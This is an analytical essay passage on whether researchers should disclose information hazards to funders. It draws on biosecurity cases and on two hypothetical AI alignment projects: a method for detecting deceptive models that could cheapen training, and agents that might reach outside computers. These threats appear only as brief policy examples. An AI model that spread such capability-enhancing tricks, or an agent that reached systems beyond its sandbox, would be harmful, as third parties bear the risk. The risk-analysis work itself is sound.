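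Most scientists keep their plans private because a competitor might "scoop" them by publishing the same result first. Esvelt told On the Media that publicity protected his own group, since copying its project would now look bad. But he said the next group would find openness harder, so he wants institutions to change the incentives. If funders required applicants to make their proposals public, he said, that "would get us most of the way there". MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016) reports that he also planned to use gene-editing patents to force laboratories to open their work to scrutiny. He and two colleagues started a project called Responsive Science, in which competing scientists would publish all their plans before trying them.

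The argument about consent applies to much alignment research. People cannot opt out of a world with more capable AI, and the owners of the computers that Project B's agents might reach cannot opt out of the experiment. Publishing Project B's plan would let security engineers its researcher has never met look for the open connection. The argument about scooping is different for Project A. A group whose gene drive project is copied by a competing biologist mainly loses credit, whereas copying Project A would itself do the harm.

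### How Esvelt reconciles openness with secrecy

Esvelt also warns that some information about pandemics is too dangerous to publish. He reconciles the two positions by asking whether the plan itself would help someone cause harm.

At first he told nobody about gene drives, not even his adviser. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he recalled waking in a cold sweat the day after he realised that the technology was possible, and staying silent until he had satisfied himself that it favoured defence over attack. A gene drive spreads slowly, because it passes only from parents to offspring. Anyone who sequences an affected organism's DNA can detect it, and a defender can build a second gene drive to overwrite the first.

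He and his colleagues then consulted experts from several fields, who agreed that the technology would be hard to misuse. They published the idea before testing it in the laboratory. They later built two gene drives in yeast, one to disable a gene and another to replace the first drive, and both worked.

For research on viruses that infect mammals, Esvelt instead recommends confidential review. Researchers who want to build a self-replicating virus from synthetic DNA would submit their plans before starting, and existing grant committees or national boards could review them. The reviewers would come from different fields, have no conflict of interest, and suggest safer ways to do the work. He accepts that some research ideas may be too hazardous to share publicly in any form. In the same article, he complains that anyone can find dangerous genetic details online, and deliberately gives no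 references for the claim.

By this reasoning, Project B's plan should be public, while Project A's should go to a few reviewers in confidence. Someone still has to decide which kind a plan is before anyone publishes it. Esvelt made the first judgement about gene drives alone, then had experts check it before he told the public. A rule of immediate publication would not have allowed that check.

### The dispute over unnamed grants

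A funder can name its grantees without publishing their full plans. The regranting platform Manifund makes its grants public. The Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023 gave purposes and amounts but listed many recipients only as "Anonymous". Fifty-two grantees, who had received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

A reader asked whether the fund should sometimes insist on publishing the details if they posed no danger and would help hold the fund accountable. A fund manager replied that some people, especially early in their careers, did not want a fairly small grant to link them publicly to effective altruism, the movement the fund comes from. Another participant had mixed feelings about this because nearly all the recipients were involved in that community, and privacy mostly kept other people from finding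 out.

One commenter sorted the unnamed grants by size and found that most were for $30,000 or less, although the larger ones accounted for more of the money. He accepted pseudonyms for junior researchers with small grants, but wanted more openness about someone receiving $200,000 a year.

The manager offered to let donors restrict their gifts to public grants. The commenter doubted that this would change anything, because the fund could spend restricted gifts on public grants and everyone else's money on private ones. The manager thought it would have an effect well before all donors restricted their gifts. If a tenth of spending went to private grants and four-fifths of donations were restricted, half of the unrestricted money would have to go to private grants, which the donors who gave it might dislike. The manager also suggested showing private reports to people who gave above a certain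 amount.

Dangerous information was only a minor reason for the privacy. The manager thought it very important that some fund should support hazardous work without demanding public reports. But the manager said that few applicants asked for privacy for this reason, and did not want to use those few to justify keeping the others private. The fund could therefore have published most of the names without revealing anything dangerous. For Project A, a public entry with a name, an amount and a vague title would reveal little about the trick, but it would not help an outsider judge the project's risks either.

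### Why publication is harder to defend than telling the funder

Nobody can withdraw a plan once it is public, so researchers who are unsure whether an idea is dangerous have a reason to wait, even if publication looks slightly better on balance. A funder who has kept the plan confidential can still agree to publish it next year.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example of a dangerous idea being acted on after only a few people were told. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but after war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His case suggests that confidential disclosure can be dangerous too, since the people he told had the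 means and a reason to act on the idea. The same may be true of an outside reviewer at an AI company, though a grant officer usually has neither the means nor a reason.

Disclosure can also reward the wrong applicants. Suppose two researchers propose Project A and only one has noticed the training trick. In the model above, if she discloses it, her proposal has a 16% chance of being funded by a single funder, while her rival's has a 69% chance, although the two projects would do equal harm. The rival has not lied, so a penalty for dishonesty would not apply to him. A funder can reduce his advantage by checking every proposal for harms itself, including those whose applicants report none.

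Requiring applicants to publish their plans has a similar weakness. If funders let applicants keep a plan confidential when they believe it is hazardous, only those who see the danger will ask, so the dangerous plans that become public will come from applicants who missed it. If funders allow no exceptions, applicants who see the danger will have to publish it, hide it from the funder, or give up the grant.

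## The case for telling funders in stages

An applicant can tell different readers different amounts instead of choosing between silence and full disclosure. Everyone at the funder who handles the application learns that a hazard exists, what kind it is and how serious it could be. One or two vetted readers also learn the mechanism. The applicant withholds the working details.

Project A's researcher might write on the form that her method could make training noticeably cheaper, and that she will explain the mechanism to someone she and the funder both trust. That person would advise the funder on whether the danger is real and what conditions to attach to the grant, without revealing the mechanism.

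Project B does not need to be disclosed to funders in stages, because limiting its harm description to two readers would only make it less likely that someone asks about the open connection.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop on modelling AI risks supported a similar division, with general findings shared widely and detailed scenarios kept for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its raw numbers, which can be more sensitive. The reverse is true of Project A, where a rough figure for the saving in training costs is fairly safe to share but the link between the readings and that saving is not.

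### Forty readers or two

A hypothetical example shows why the number of readers matters. Suppose Project A has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, on whatever scale the funder uses to weigh harms against benefits. The expected harm is 10, so a review that halves the chance reduces the expected harm by 5. Suppose also that a leak of the mechanism would cause a harm of 20. This is less than 100 because many people who might hear of the mechanism would not believe it or could not use it.

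If 40 people learn the mechanism and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the leak formula gives a 33% chance of at least one leak. The expected loss is 6.6, which is more than the review saves. With two readers, the chance is 2% and the expected loss is 0.4. On these figures, telling funders is worthwhile only if there are fewer than 29 readers.

| Who learns the mechanism | Saved by review | Expected loss from leaks | Net gain |
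|---|---|---|---|
| 40 readers | 5 | 6.6 | −1.6 |
| 40 readers who remove the whole risk | 10 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 2 readers | 5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| 2 readers, one with a 20% chance of leaking | 5 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 readers, plus a tenth of 38 others who work it out from the warning | 5 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 2 readers, plus half of 38 others who work it out from the warning | 5 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

Forty readers would probably notice more than two would. But even if they removed the risk entirely, the funder would gain less than from two readers who halved it. If each reader had only a 0.1% chance of leaking, the loss from 40 readers would be only 0.8, and they would be the better choice if they removed 60% of the risk while two removed half.

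The last two rows matter most for Project A, because everyone who sees the warning also sees a description of the method. Both rows are based on the assumption that readers who work out the mechanism leak it as rarely as vetted readers do. Those who work it out may be less careful, because they haven't promised to keep it secret.

A second vetted reader adds little exposure and guards against one person's mistake. In the earlier model of funders' errors, a single reader has a 16% chance of wrongly approving a project worth −1. If two readers with independent errors must both approve it, that chance falls to 2.5%. However, the chance of blocking a project worth +1 rises from 16% to 29%, so the funder should decide in advance what happens when the readers disagree.

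Applying to several funders weakens the protection. If five funders each appoint their own pair, ten people learn the mechanism and the expected loss rises to 1.9. The funders could share one pair, but then all five would depend on the same two people's judgement.

### Navaie's rules for withholding research

Navaie has proposed detailed rules for restricting access to alignment research. They include four disclosure levels:

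| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, tests, overall results and a summary of what remains uncertain |
| L1: public with redactions | Public material without the prompts, model weights or attack details that could add capabilities, and a logged reason for removing them |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, only to vetted outsiders who will repeat the work or try to break it, under agreed terms |
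| L3: delayed release | At first, only the fact that a restriction exists and the reason for it, then the material once the risk has fallen or protections exist |

Navaie compares this to the way drug companies publish their trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug.

A committee decides on each restriction. It has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. Where the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company's internal safety team can take the expert's place, but the company must still name an external reviewer if the research claims to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For claims that people will use to justify an AI release or a governance decision, Navaie requires a formal body with standing members and recorded minutes, like the boards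 that review medical experiments.

The committee completes and signs a template with five parts. The answers for Project A might look like this:

| Part of the template | Possible answer for Project A |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how and on what scale | Any developer of large models could use the readings to train more cheaply |
| How plausible and how large the harm is | Plausible, because a similar method has worked, but probably modest for larger models |
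| What could reduce the risk | Removing the readings that identify unneeded training examples |
| Which disclosure level applies | L1 for the paper, L2 for the code |
| When to reconsider | In a year, or when someone else publishes the link |

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. Otherwise, it adds an entry to a public log giving the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering and the names of the members who signed, without revealing the material itself.

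Anyone can appeal through a public channel for corrections, arguing that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction has outlasted its review date. A new committee then considers the case, and at least half its members must have played no part in the first decision. The publication also names the original members, so critics know whom to challenge. Navaie hopes that being named will make members reason more carefully, but it could also discourage people from serving.

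All of this is a proposal. Navaie's validation tested a scale for grading how well published papers follow the wider code of research practice, not the committee procedure that forms part of that code. One person did most of the scoring of eight influential alignment papers, and a second independently scored three of them. They gave the same mark in 83% of 24 comparisons. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79. This suggests that different people can apply the scale in much the same way, although the sample was tiny. The validation provides no evidence that a committee can recognise a hazard, keep a secret or reach a decision before a grant deadline.

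Navaie suggests a later trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts the code for one group of projects and compares the results with those of a control group. The trial could include the committee, but the committee's effect would be hard to separate from that of the other rules.

### Adapting the rules to a proposal

Navaie designed the disclosure levels and the committee procedure for research outputs, so applying them to funding proposals extends their use. At the application stage there may be no code or data to restrict, only a prediction about what the work will produce. A public log entry at that point would reveal a hazard that nobody had confirmed. The funder could keep the entry private and publish it with the eventual paper, but until then outsiders could not appeal against the restriction because they would not know about it. Even an appeal by the applicant would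 reveal the possible hazard to more people.

An independent researcher would also struggle to assemble the committee. She can fill one of the three places herself, but she has to find a safety reviewer and an expert in network internals for the other two, probably without money to pay them or a lawyer to draft a confidentiality agreement. She may have to reveal something about the hazard to find out whether they are suitable. If she chooses friends, the funder has reason to doubt their independence, but she may not know how discreet strangers are.

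The funder could do this more easily, because it can pay a standing group of readers and ask them to sign agreements before any application arrives. Stanford has a similar panel that reviews some AI proposals before the money is released. The applicant could object to a reader, such as one who works for a company that would profit from cheaper training, but she would not choose the readers alone.

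Another possibility is to use an existing organisation. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose confidential review for some papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They suggest that government AI safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, or trusted academic laboratories could host the review. Reviewers would serve three-year terms and could not review papers by anyone they had collaborated with in the previous five years. This would limit favouritism, but in a small field it could also exclude many of the people who understand the work.

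Capacity is another problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit their pilot to five papers per conference cycle. If a fund received 90 applications a month and one in 50 needed a vetted reader, it would have five such applications in less than three months.

Navaie acknowledges that strict standards could favour established organisations and shut out researchers with fewer resources. To offset this, Navaie wants funders to pay for independent checks of research, and suggests setting aside 5–10% of safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Funders that require confidential review could likewise pay for it, so that independent researchers don't have to find the money before they have a grant.

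### RAND's assessment before, during and after a project

One conversation before the grant may not be enough. Project A's researcher noticed the training trick only while developing her method, so a researcher who applied before then would have had nothing to report.

In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure for checking repeatedly for hazards. They developed it for the Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies at the research organisation RAND, and intend it for scientists, funders and research managers. It covers information hazards in biosecurity, not AI alignment research or laboratory accidents.

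Researchers complete Part I while writing a proposal, usually in less than half an hour. They first state whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. Those who answer "no" can skip the remaining questions about hazards. Those who answer "yes" or "maybe" describe the information, who could exploit it, and what harm it might cause and how severe that would be. They also propose ways to reduce the risk and explain how they plan to share the results. Other questions cover benefits, including any that the world would lose if the researchers withheld their findings.

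The organisation's leaders review the answers and decide whether the project can go ahead. For difficult cases, they can consult an independent group of experts, but the group only advises.

If the project starts, the researchers complete Part II within eight weeks, and no later than halfway through. It has 16 questions and usually takes about an hour. By then the researchers should have a clearer idea of what they might find. They score the likelihood and consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and the scores place the project on a five-by-five grid with four possible outcomes:

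- Low-risk research proceeds without restrictions.
- Intermediate-risk research proceeds, but the researchers publish it without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data.
- High-risk research proceeds, but only selected people who need to know receive the results.
- Critical-risk research does not go ahead.

For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls into the intermediate group. When the work ends, the researchers repeat both parts before publishing anything. The leaders compare the new answers with the earlier ones and look for unexpected hazards.

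Atanda and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the grid, because it can give a 0.01% chance of disaster the same score as a 1% chance, even though the expected harm of the second is 100 times greater. They recommend calculating expected harm more directly when an event is unlikely but very severe. Many people think the most serious risks from AI are of this kind.

They refined the questions in a tabletop exercise and in dry runs with RAND projects. Those trials can show whether staff understand the forms, but not whether the forms help them find hazards they would otherwise miss.

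A funder of independent researchers could take over the leaders' role, but it would need to handle the forms differently. RAND's categories restrict who receives a project's results, but Part I already requires a written description of the dangerous information, which for Project A might include the whole mechanism. The funder could keep only the first question and a severity rating on the general application form, and have vetted readers ask the rest in person.

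### Sharing findings only with people who reduce risk

In 2023, Guest and colleagues suggested that researchers could share some dual-use alignment findings only with people working directly on safeguards for powerful AI systems. They thought national AI safety institutes might be well placed to arrange this. They noted that Britain's institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had expressed some intention to help organisations exchange such information.

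They also conceded that the approach "will often not be an appropriate strategy". It goes against scientific norms of openness and makes findings harder for other researchers to check or build on. These drawbacks are smaller for a funding proposal, because scientists do not usually publish proposals. A vetted reader can check a proposal that might otherwise go unchecked, and the researcher can still publish her safety findings later.

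Choosing readers by their job is not enough. Many people who build safeguards for the most powerful systems work for the companies that train them. They could use Project A to catch deceptive models, but their colleagues could use it to save money. A government institute has less commercial interest in the trick, but it may not be able to control who learns about it. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted said that limiting the spread of information is very difficult once a government has it, even when it is meant only for those who need to know.

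### What a bare warning gives away

Leake's objection to warning labels applies to the first stage too. Telling a dozen people that Project A could make training cheaper might lead one of them to look for the method.

Computer security offers a partial comparison. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sends a detailed technical description of each flaw to whoever maintains the software. The team usually publishes its report 30 days after a fix becomes available, or after 90 days if there is no fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). In July 2025 it began a trial in which it also tells the public that it has reported a flaw, within about a week of doing so. The trial aims to shorten the delay between the first fix and its arrival on people's devices (Willis, 2025). For instance, a chipmaker may fix a driver long before phone makers include the fix in their updates.

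The entries in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list the product, company, report date and deadline, but do not explain the flaw. The team was still adding entries more than a year after the trial began, so it evidently considered the risk acceptable. SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy* reports that the policy is not expected to affect how attackers exploit new flaws, but this is only a prediction.

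Project A's warning would reach far fewer people than these announcements, but it would give them more information. An attacker who learns that Apple's image software has a flaw somewhere still has to search a huge amount of code. A reader of Project A's proposal has a description of one method and knows that it can make training cheaper.

The applicant could make the warning vaguer by mentioning only a possible gain in capabilities, or by leaving out how serious it is. But Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) objects that a warning with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. A funder who received such a warning might reject a harmless project or ignore a dangerous one.

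A vetted reader could help find the right wording by studying the method and the proposed warning, then trying to guess the mechanism before being told it. If the reader guesses it quickly, the applicant should shorten the warning or the description of the method before anyone else sees them. If the method alone reveals the mechanism, a vaguer warning will not help, and the funder should restrict the whole proposal.

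### Secrecy as a cover for weak work

An applicant could also invent or exaggerate a hazard to make ordinary work look important, or to keep critics away from it. People who issue warnings sometimes benefit from them. Schneier on Security notes that Google gains when its announcements reduce confidence in competitors' products.

Vishwarupe and colleagues address this problem for published claims that powerful AI systems are safe enough. They make the strength of a claim depend on who can check the evidence. Authors can make the claim at full strength if the evidence is public, and with some qualifications if confidential reviewers have examined it. If the reviewers cannot see it either, authors may mention the claim as background but not use it to justify releasing a system. Reviewers can also decide that material is not sensitive enough to withhold, and the conference can reject authors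 who asked for secrecy in bad faith.

A funder could apply the same principle to benefits. Project A's researcher describes her method openly and conceals only how it could do harm, so the funder can still judge whether the method is likely to catch deceptive models. If she claimed a great safety benefit that she could not reveal to anyone, the funder should give her no credit for it.

Funders would be less wise to count a potential harm against the applicant, because she could avoid the penalty by not mentioning it. Participants quoted in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested protecting people from liability when they report risks. A funder could offer a smaller protection by promising to give anyone who reports a hazard a chance to change the plan before rejecting it.

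Vishwarupe and colleagues want a panel of five to seven reviewers for evidence about especially dangerous subjects, such as cyberattacks or deception by AI systems, and would accept a single reviewer for less hazardous material. The larger panel is harder for one biased or mistaken person to sway, but it exposes the most dangerous material to the most people. In the calculation for Project A, the expected loss is 1.4 with seven readers and 0.2 with one. Even 1.4 is well below the 5 that the review saves, so a funder with serious doubts about an applicant could reasonably ask for more than two readers.

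The funder also needs to know how thorough the confidential review was. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares ways of reporting on confidential assessments of AI systems, from publishing nothing to publishing a summary. The summary would cover the assessment's scope, main findings, limits and recommendations, and the access the evaluators had, but leave out the detailed evidence. A vetted reader could give the funder a similar summary of Project A. If it showed that the reader had talked to the researcher for an hour and seen no experimental results, the funder would know not to rely too heavily on the verdict.

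## Whether describing a harm makes it more likely

Describing a harm adds danger only if a reader then does harm that they would otherwise have done later or not at all. Lewis and colleagues give two examples of warnings that seem to have had this effect despite having no technical content. When Western governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that they thought such weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. Decades later, American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Both examples are anecdotes that depend on someone's account of what other people were thinking.

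Staying silent about a danger can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues point out that people who don't know about a danger are more likely to cause it by accident and less able to prepare for it. The effect of describing a danger therefore depends on who reads the description and what they can do with it.

### A model of attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research does more to help people misuse it than to help people prevent the misuse.

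In the model, how much publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and whether they can use it. Their ability to use it depends on whether they read and understand research, and on how much money, equipment and further knowledge they need. The same factors apply to defenders, but defenders also need a fix, so publication helps them more if it brings many people to work on the problem, if a good solution exists, and if that solution is easy to spread.

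The danger that a disclosure adds from a single potential attacker is the probability that they cause the harm if they read it, minus the probability that they cause it if they don't. The difference is small for someone who could not use the idea or who would have found it without help. It is largest for people in between, who could use the idea but would not have thought of it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

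An original insight helps skilled researchers who had nearly reached it themselves, while finished code helps people with less skill. For Project A, explaining the mechanism would therefore mainly help competent developers, and giving working details would make less skilled developers a danger too.

Flaws are much easier to fix in some fields than in others. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks and update users' software automatically, so computer security researchers have good reason to publish flaws after warning the company. In 2003 one of them applied the same practice to door locks, showing that someone with an ordinary key could work out the master key to a whole building. He knew of no simple fix short of replacing the lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

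Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in locks, are hard to patch. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their analysis leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, which could outweigh the added risk.

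They also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers already contain most of it. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. Project A's researcher could use this excuse, because Shi and colleagues have already published a similar method. But if every researcher reasoned this way, the field could reveal a dangerous technique bit by bit. The rule weighs less against telling one vetted reader about a technique, since the whole field could do that without making its secrets public.

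### What the model implies for Projects A and B

The model gives different answers for the two projects:

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | A developer who wants cheaper training | The researcher, by accident |
| Would they have the knowledge anyway? | Leading developers might, others are less likely to | He may learn of the open connection only when an agent uses it |
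| Could they do harm with the description? | Yes, a competent engineer could start within a week | No, it would help him avoid the harm |
| Is there a fix? | The researcher can remove the revealing readings before release, but not afterwards | He can close the connection |
| Who can help to apply the fix? | The researcher and whoever sets the conditions of the grant | Anyone who notices the mistake |

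Project A's developer is not an attacker in the usual sense, but Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their model also applies to people who use research carelessly or put other goals ahead of its risks. A public description of the training trick would reach many such developers, but only a few people could use it to prevent the harm, so most of the protective benefit comes from telling those few.

For accidents like Project B's, Shevlane and Dafoe note that the remedy is often to repair the technology itself, and that researchers can do this before they release anything. Describing the harm is part of the remedy because it helps reviewers see where to look.

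### Mousepox and bird flu

Lewis and colleagues examine three biological cases in which scientists disagreed about the effects of disclosure.

After the altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, the Australian government favoured publishing the result, mainly to reduce the risk of accidents. Another laboratory might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. There were stories of researchers who had thrown out their virus stocks after an alarming result and published nothing. If the stories were true, laboratories were already finding such dangers independently and leaving others unprepared by not reporting them.

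Critics replied that the paper could help only someone who wanted to make smallpox more dangerous. Others thought it was useful because it showed that vaccines might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues do not say which effect was larger, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper.

The second case began in 2011, when two research teams altered H5N1, a strain of bird flu, so that it could spread between mammals in the laboratory. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but did not spread easily from person to person. A US government advisory board recommended against publishing the papers, and a moratorium on such research followed. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), the papers appeared in full after a long and heated debate.

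Opponents feared the results would make it much easier to create a damaging strain. Supporters wanted scientists who monitor wild birds to know which natural changes to look for. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors". Publication helps a person who wants to misuse the virus, but secrecy makes it harder to notice the virus evolving the same way naturally. The two sides never settled the argument, though the government introduced new checks on some proposals before funding them.

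### What secrecy about a toxin cost

The third case, the botulinum toxin announced in 2013, is the clearest example of what can happen when scientists withhold a hazard's details. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health found the toxin in a sample from a sick baby and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, knew of no earlier life-science paper whose authors had removed information for security reasons.

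The researchers had consulted federal officials first, but NPR found that the officials had not recommended keeping the sequence secret. The officials wanted a living sample of the bacterium to test the antitoxins in the national stockpile. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for one in 2011 and received it in January 2014. The California team refused requests for the sample or the sequence from researchers in Germany and Wisconsin, who said they needed one or the other to check whether the toxin was new. The German researcher added that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients.

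Once government scientists had the sample, they found that the danger was smaller than reported. The CDC's Robert Tauxe said in NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) that the stockpiled antitoxin contained antibodies that protected against the new toxin. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the published results, the antitoxin worked in both mice and cultured nerve cells. The scientist who led the tests guessed that the California team had used an older and weaker product. However, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that existing antitoxins are much less efficient against this toxin than against the standard ones. The original researchers were therefore wrong that no treatment worked, but they had some reason to be concerned.

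Because of the delay, the CDC waited more than two years to start a test that would correct a false alarm. If the alarm had been true, developers of a new antitoxin would have lost the same amount of time. Other scientists also had to determine the genetic sequence again, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration published it in December 2014, after early tests had shown that the treatment worked.

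Withholding the material from other experts caused much of this problem and was not necessary to keep the sequence out of a journal. NPR reports that when the Wisconsin researcher complained in a letter to the journal, its editors replied that they had expected the California team to share its data and samples with reputable scientists. In a commentary that CIDRAP summarises, the geneticist Paul Keim praised the decision to publish a warning without the dangerous details, but argued that vetted laboratories should have received the sequence in confidence. He suggested that a neutral third party could hold such data, or that secrecy could end on a fixed date.

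If Project A's researcher tells nobody how the trick works, nobody can discover that she has overestimated it.

### Three recommendations from the biological cases

From these cases Lewis and colleagues derive three recommendations:

1. Scientists should try to predict which work will produce hazardous information before they begin.
2. They should describe how, and how much, the information would help both well-meaning and malicious people.
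3. They should disclose it in the way that puts plausible malicious users at the greatest disadvantage.

The worst plausible outcome affects how strong the reason for disclosure must be. Lewis and colleagues think the toxin was more likely to be used for terrorism than to cause a global catastrophe, and that faster testing probably justified at least limited disclosure. A vaccine-resistant smallpox virus could threaten civilisation, so they would want a stronger reason to publish the mousepox result.

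The number and ability of potential misusers also matter. Publishing an easily discovered fact helps little if the only plausible misusers are a few experts, but if there are many unskilled ones, it may remove an obstacle that most of them could not overcome alone. When scientists are unsure how dangerous something is, Lewis and colleagues recommend caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. They also consider information that resolves the uncertainty very valuable, and a vetted reader's opinion on Project A would provide such information.

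Suggested ways to follow the third recommendation include checking who gets access to information and not pointing out a misuse that readers could infer. Someone who applied the second suggestion to a grant form would leave out the harm, which seems to conflict with the recommendation to describe it. A researcher can do both by describing the harm to a vetted reader and not drawing attention to it elsewhere.

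### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life uses mainly one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems might fail to recognise them and that natural predators might be unable to control them, so an escaped strain could spread through people, animals and plants.

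The general idea was already public. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), Ornes recounts how chemists pointed out in the 1990s that natural life would have no defence against a mirror organism. Yet when about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in February 2019 to suggest projects for America's National Science Foundation, they recommended work towards mirror bacteria. One participant later recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had attended. The foundation and government bodies in China and Germany funded early research.

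The inquiry that led to the warning began at a different funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where a staff member studying catastrophic biological risks suggested looking into mirror life. Open Philanthropy also supported the work of Lewis and colleagues and of Shevlane and Dafoe, so one funder has backed much of the thinking about such disclosures. The following sequence comes from Ornes and from Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*.

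| When | Who learned of the concern |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy starts funding Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including mirror life |
| February 2022 | Esvelt tells the microbiologist David Relman, who consults ecologists, immunologists and other experts he knows |
| Late 2023 to early 2024 | A larger group, including a biologist who had shared the first American grant for such work, tries to prove the fear wrong |
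| Second half of 2024 | The group briefs the White House, security officials, American science funders, other governments and the United Nations |
| A few weeks before publication | Members of a biology security committee hear about it under embargo |
| 12 December 2024 | Thirty-eight scientists publish an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report |

Ornes does not date every briefing, but one of the scientists said they were trying not to "blindside anybody". The article, as quoted in RTTNews' *Experts Warn Against Development Of Lab-Grown Mirror Bacteria*, recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be allowed and that "funders make clear that they will not support such work".

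The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave $30,000 in 2024 for scientists to discuss the threat from mirror life, according to its *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* (2024). The foundation later announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders either ruled out work aimed at mirror life or told synthetic biologists that their funded work should avoid enabling it. UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

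These were mostly statements of intent. In 2026 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* still asked forecasters whether a large private funder would adopt a formal policy on mirror biology by the end of 2030. Work on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs, can continue. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the group that issued the warning, supported this.

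It is unclear whether the 2024 warning about mirror life itself created danger. The geneticist George Church, whom Zadeh quotes, said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. But Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that mirror life is likely 10 to 30 years away. If that is right, few people who read the warning in 2024 could have acted on it, while funders still had time to change course. The biologist Andrew Ellington doubted that mirror bacteria would survive well, and in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* he questioned raising the alarm so early. Nobody has yet created such an organism, so we cannot tell from experience whether the scientists were right about the danger or about publishing it.

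Even after the warning, researchers were still careful about which details they shared. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* describes a project to map the technical steps that could lead to mirror life. The project's team is working with other organisations to minimise information hazards while advising funders and governments.

The warning about mirror life deterred scientists who wanted new medicines or a better understanding of life, because an escaped organism would threaten them too. Project A's warning would affect a developer differently, because the developer would get the savings on training while much of the risk would fall on other people. This is a strong reason not to publish the trick, even for someone who approves of how scientists handled mirror life. The early private consultations, which Esvelt began with one expert who might have shown him that he was wrong, are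 a better model for Project A's researcher.

### Evidence from AI research

The evidence that descriptions of AI hazards cause harm is also anecdotal. In 2019 OpenAI warned that people could misuse its text generator GPT-2, for example to mass-produce fake news, and initially withheld the trained versions of its larger models. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students then built and published their own version to show that copying it was easy and that partial secrecy was therefore futile. OpenAI's decision to withhold the models gave the students a reason to reproduce one, although they did not intend to misuse it.

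Another team built Grover, a program that writes fake news, to study how to detect such articles. When the researchers used their detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A forger with access to the detector could filter articles in the same way, so a tool made for safety can help with misuse. The experiment is evidence that this misuse is possible, but it does not show that a forger has done it.

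The more recent result from Shi and colleagues shows a similar transfer from interpretability to training, but the gain was small for the larger models. It concerns a published technique rather than a warning. These cases don't show how often safety findings speed up capabilities or help misusers. People are also more likely to report an idea that spread and worked than one that nobody used.

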